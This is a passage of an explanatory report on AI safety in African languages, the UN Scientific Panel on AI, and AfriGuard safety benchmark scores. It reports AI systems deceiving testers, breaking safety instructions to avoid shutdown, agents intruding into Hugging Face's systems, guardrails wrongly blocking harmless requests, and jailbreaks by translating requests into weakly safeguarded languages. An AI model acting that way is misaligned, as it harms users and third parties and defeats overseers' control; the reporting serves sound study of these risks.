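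The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* partly answers her legal question. It reports that only 12 of Africa's 54 countries have a national AI policy, and Uganda is not one of them. A policy isn't a law, and a country without one can still apply its existing rules on fraud or privacy to AI. But the lack of policies suggests that most governments have yet to decide who should deal with the problems.

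In her quotations from Kampala, she doesn't mention misinformation, although it was one of the panel's subjects. Scott Timcke, of the think tank Research ICT Africa, warned about it, saying that people are badly placed to detect problems in technology. David Gonahasa, of Uganda's science ministry, thought that people often feared AI because they didn't understand it. Her quotations don't show whose view was closer to hers.

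According to Lawi, Nakatumba-Nabende and Marivate said at Wikimania that generative AI could improve access to knowledge but posed serious risks if unchecked. Lawi also mentions misinformation, bias and factual errors, but attributes those concerns to "some discussions" rather than to either speaker. In Lawi's only direct quotation from her, Nakatumba-Nabende said she wanted AI to support "our mission", presumably Wikipedia's, and praised speech recognition that helps local communities. The Wikimania programme page for another speaker, Selena Deckelmann, describes a session on how the Wikipedia movement should adapt to technological change, but there appears to be no public transcript of the session.

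### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. It publishes an annual report for governments to discuss at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and can issue shorter briefs on urgent subjects. It cannot set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy, according to the panel's *FAQ*.

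More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 names, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that they would serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, so Nakatumba-Nabende speaks for neither Uganda nor Makerere. Members must also disclose potential conflicts of interest. This rule matters for the members who work at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, and also for academics whose research a technology company has funded, as Google has funded hers.

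When she was appointed to the panel, she told AI4D that she saw a chance to "bring scientific evidence from the Global South" on how people develop and govern AI. That is a view about where evidence should come from, and it doesn't show which risks she thinks are most important. Tegawendé Bissyandé, a computer scientist from Burkina Faso who joined the panel with her, was more specific, promising to press for assessments that covered AI safety and security as well as linguistic inclusion.

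### What the panel has published

In its first report, in July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) agreed that evidence from the Global South was lacking. Most research on the effects of AI comes from rich, English-speaking settings. Developers build and test AI for only a small fraction of the more than 7,000 languages people speak. The panel said that over 1,000 languages now have enough speakers, data and digital infrastructure for AI to include them meaningfully, if the work is funded.

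The panel argued that being able to use AI is only part of the problem of unequal access. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15%, and all other countries shared the rest. A country that relies on foreign models and data centres may gain access to AI but have little control over its standards and safeguards. This argument is close to Nakatumba-Nabende's case for African researchers building AI themselves.

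The panel's central warning, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page puts it, is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The July report describes three dangers that people who worry about catastrophic risk often raise:

- **Misuse:** AI could let people with little expertise commit fraud, attack computer systems or misuse biotechnology.
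- **Deception:** some AI systems mislead people about what they know, plan or can do. Some can also recognise a test, so a good result may not show how they will behave later.
- **Loss of control:** there are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, some have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

In September the panel released a brief on an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are AI systems that plan and act with little supervision. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release about the brief, co-chair Yoshua Bengio said the incident combined a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment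 that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat uncertainty about one as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

Hugging Face also hosts WAXAL, the dataset Makerere helped to collect. The press release mentions no damage to datasets, but the case shows that African researchers can depend on systems that may be affected by a failure at an American company.

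### Where her concerns and the panel's meet

Nakatumba-Nabende's views most closely match the global debate on whether governments can keep up with AI. When the July report came out, Bengio said that AI was outpacing governments' ability to adapt, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). She had raised much the same question about African regulators a year earlier.

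They worried about different failures, though. She feared that Africa would get AI late or without the institutions to manage it, while Bengio warned that increasingly capable AI could cause catastrophic harm, on its own or in the hands of malicious users. The remedies could conflict. Slowing work on the most powerful models would give researchers time to learn how to control them. It might also give African countries time to catch up, or it might protect the leading companies' advantage.

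Open models present a more practical conflict. According to the July report, local developers can adapt a model they have downloaded, keep sensitive data in the country and continue using the model even if its maker objects. But anyone who downloads the model can also remove its safeguards, and the maker can't detect it. Nakatumba-Nabende's lab depends on adapting open models. The danger is small for speech recognition, since software that transcribes Luganda is little help to an attacker. It would be greater if the lab came to rely on open models that could also break into computer systems.

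She has made no known public statement about catastrophic risk from AI. This does not show that she either dismisses or shares the concern, because her long interview took place before ChatGPT was released, the 2025 events were about other subjects, and her statements for announcements were only a sentence or two long.

The panel's July report warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks could lead to catastrophic outcomes. Its members, including Nakatumba-Nabende, affirm broad agreement with the findings, but the report also states that no member is expected to endorse every point. Her membership alone therefore isn't enough to attribute that warning to her.

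She was also not among the panel members whom the news agency AFP quoted in September criticising "apocalyptic" talk about AI. The story, published in New Vision as *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026), names three: Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and the panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. AFP had asked about recent statements such as one by Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, who said AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

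Barral replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa objected to a debate in which either killer robots are coming or nothing much matters. Bengio wanted people to separate what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and to discuss how severe the risks might be. They objected mainly to how people talk about the risks. None of them said extreme risks were unreal, and the panel published its brief on loss of control the same day.

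### Does extreme risk crowd out present harms?

Several African researchers have tried to change what the safety debate is about. EthicsLab's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025) reports on a webinar about whose safety is at stake in Africa, rather than about rogue algorithms and threats to humanity's existence. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) stresses that weak cybersecurity, data literacy and governance leave people more exposed when AI causes harm. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) also points to fragile institutions and dependence on foreign powers, and lists deepfakes among the key risks.

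Attention to extreme risks could crowd out work on such harms because Uganda has few AI specialists, and Nakatumba-Nabende's centre is training only a dozen or so more. If these specialists spend their time on systems that nobody in Uganda is building, they will have less time to check a tool that gives farmers bad advice today. International funders could make this worse by offering grants mainly for the risks that worry them. The argument is plausible, but it is hard to prove that money spent on extreme risks would otherwise have gone to present ones.

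Talk of autonomous AI may also distract people from the companies responsible for it. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train it. He points out that the panel blames harm mainly on decisions about design and deployment. His criticism fits present harms well, because someone chose which languages to leave out of the training data. It fits less well with loss of control, where the worry is that AI will behave in ways its developers did not choose, though they would still be responsible for releasing it.

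The opposing argument is that present and extreme risks often come from the same weaknesses. The panel gives the example of a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages. A safeguard that works only in English would not stop a model from helping with it. The problem would not stay in East Africa, because anyone who wants dangerous instructions can translate a request into a language where the safeguards are weaker. Testing a model in Hausa or Zulu therefore also helps show whether its safety training works in unfamiliar conditions.

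The overlap has limits. Better safeguards in Luganda could prevent some misuse, but would do little about an AI agent that hides its aims from the people testing it. Ugandans could still suffer if such an agent got out of control, so the problem concerns them too.

### Which languages can researchers test?

The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (October 2026) is a first step towards measuring this overlap. It combines four factors to assess which African languages should go into future safety tests: the amount of text available, how well AI models already perform, the number of speakers, and whether a country where the language is spoken has an AI policy. It also included questionnaires for native speakers.

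The researchers rated 15 languages fully ready, including Swahili, Hausa and Zulu, 10 mostly ready and 33 emerging. Luganda is in the emerging group. They say the rest of Africa's more than 2,000 languages need foundational support. This lowest group therefore includes Acholi, Lumasaba and Runyankore-Rukiga, three of the five languages for which Nakatumba-Nabende's team built datasets.

"Ready" here means ready for researchers to test, so a language can be fully ready even if AI safeguards work poorly in it. If researchers follow the ranking and begin with the most ready languages, speakers of the others will wait longest to learn whether AI is safe for them.

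The shortage of text in African languages makes this worse. These languages account for less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2, a large collection of web text for training AI models. Developers often create safety tests by machine-translating English ones, so where the translation is poor, they may miss failures that a native speaker would notice.

### Do safeguards hold in African languages?

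*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) provides a direct test in ten African languages, including Swahili, Amharic, Hausa and Zulu but not Luganda. An AI model invented situations set in particular African countries, then wrote two harmless and two harmful requests for each. Native speakers checked the situations, labelled the requests as safe or unsafe and reviewed the machine translations. This produced about 2,000 requests per language.

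The team then gave a sample of the requests to ten AI models, and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored the replies. A good reply refused a harmful request properly or helped with a harmless one. The table gives scores out of 100 for six of the models.

| Model | Safety in African languages | Safety in English | Language quality in African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 |
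| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 77.4 | 46.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 46.3 | 82.2 | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 |

Every model was less safe in African languages, but the best lost only about two points, while Llama 3.1 lost 44. The panel's statement that models more readily produce unsafe answers in low-resource languages is therefore right, but the size of the gap varies greatly between models. The weakest results came from small models that developers can download and run cheaply, which universities and start-ups with little computing power are especially likely to choose.

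The top score may be slightly too high, because OpenAI made both the judge and GPT-5.6 Luna. The requests also began as machine-generated English, so they may lack the slang and mixed languages that real users write in.

Many developers add a separate filter, called a guardrail model, to catch harmful requests. Azime and colleagues found that nearly half of the filters they tested scored about 53% or less at telling safe requests from unsafe ones in African languages. Guessing would score about 50%. Some filters let harmful requests through. Others blocked harmless requests, and this could make a service useless to the people it was built for.

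Some of the apparent safety was accidental. Models often failed to help with harmful requests because they produced garbled or incomplete text. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports that an untuned model appeared to refuse all 500 harmful requests in Hausa, but this was because it was bad at the language. Its refusals were of low quality in 96% of cases, and it was also unhelpful on 74% of harmless requests.

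This matters for Nakatumba-Nabende's work because she wants models to be much better at African languages. A model fluent in Luganda will be more useful to farmers, but it could also help fraudsters unless its developers train it to refuse harmful requests in Luganda too. The local data she calls for therefore needs to include safety data as well as ordinary sentences and recordings.

There is some evidence that such data works. When Azime and colleagues trained a small model, Tiny Aya Earth, on examples of requests and suitable replies, its score for recognising unsafe requests in African languages rose from 75.5% to 86.8%. Sunflower, the Ugandan model from Sunbird AI, did well at the harder task of sorting requests into ten types of harm, scoring 55% in African languages and 58% in English. The Lacuna Fund, which also supported Makerere's five-language datasets, helped pay for *AfriGuard*.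 Extending the tests to Luganda would require Ugandans to judge which situations are realistic and to correct the translations, much as Makerere's linguists and volunteers have done for its other datasets.
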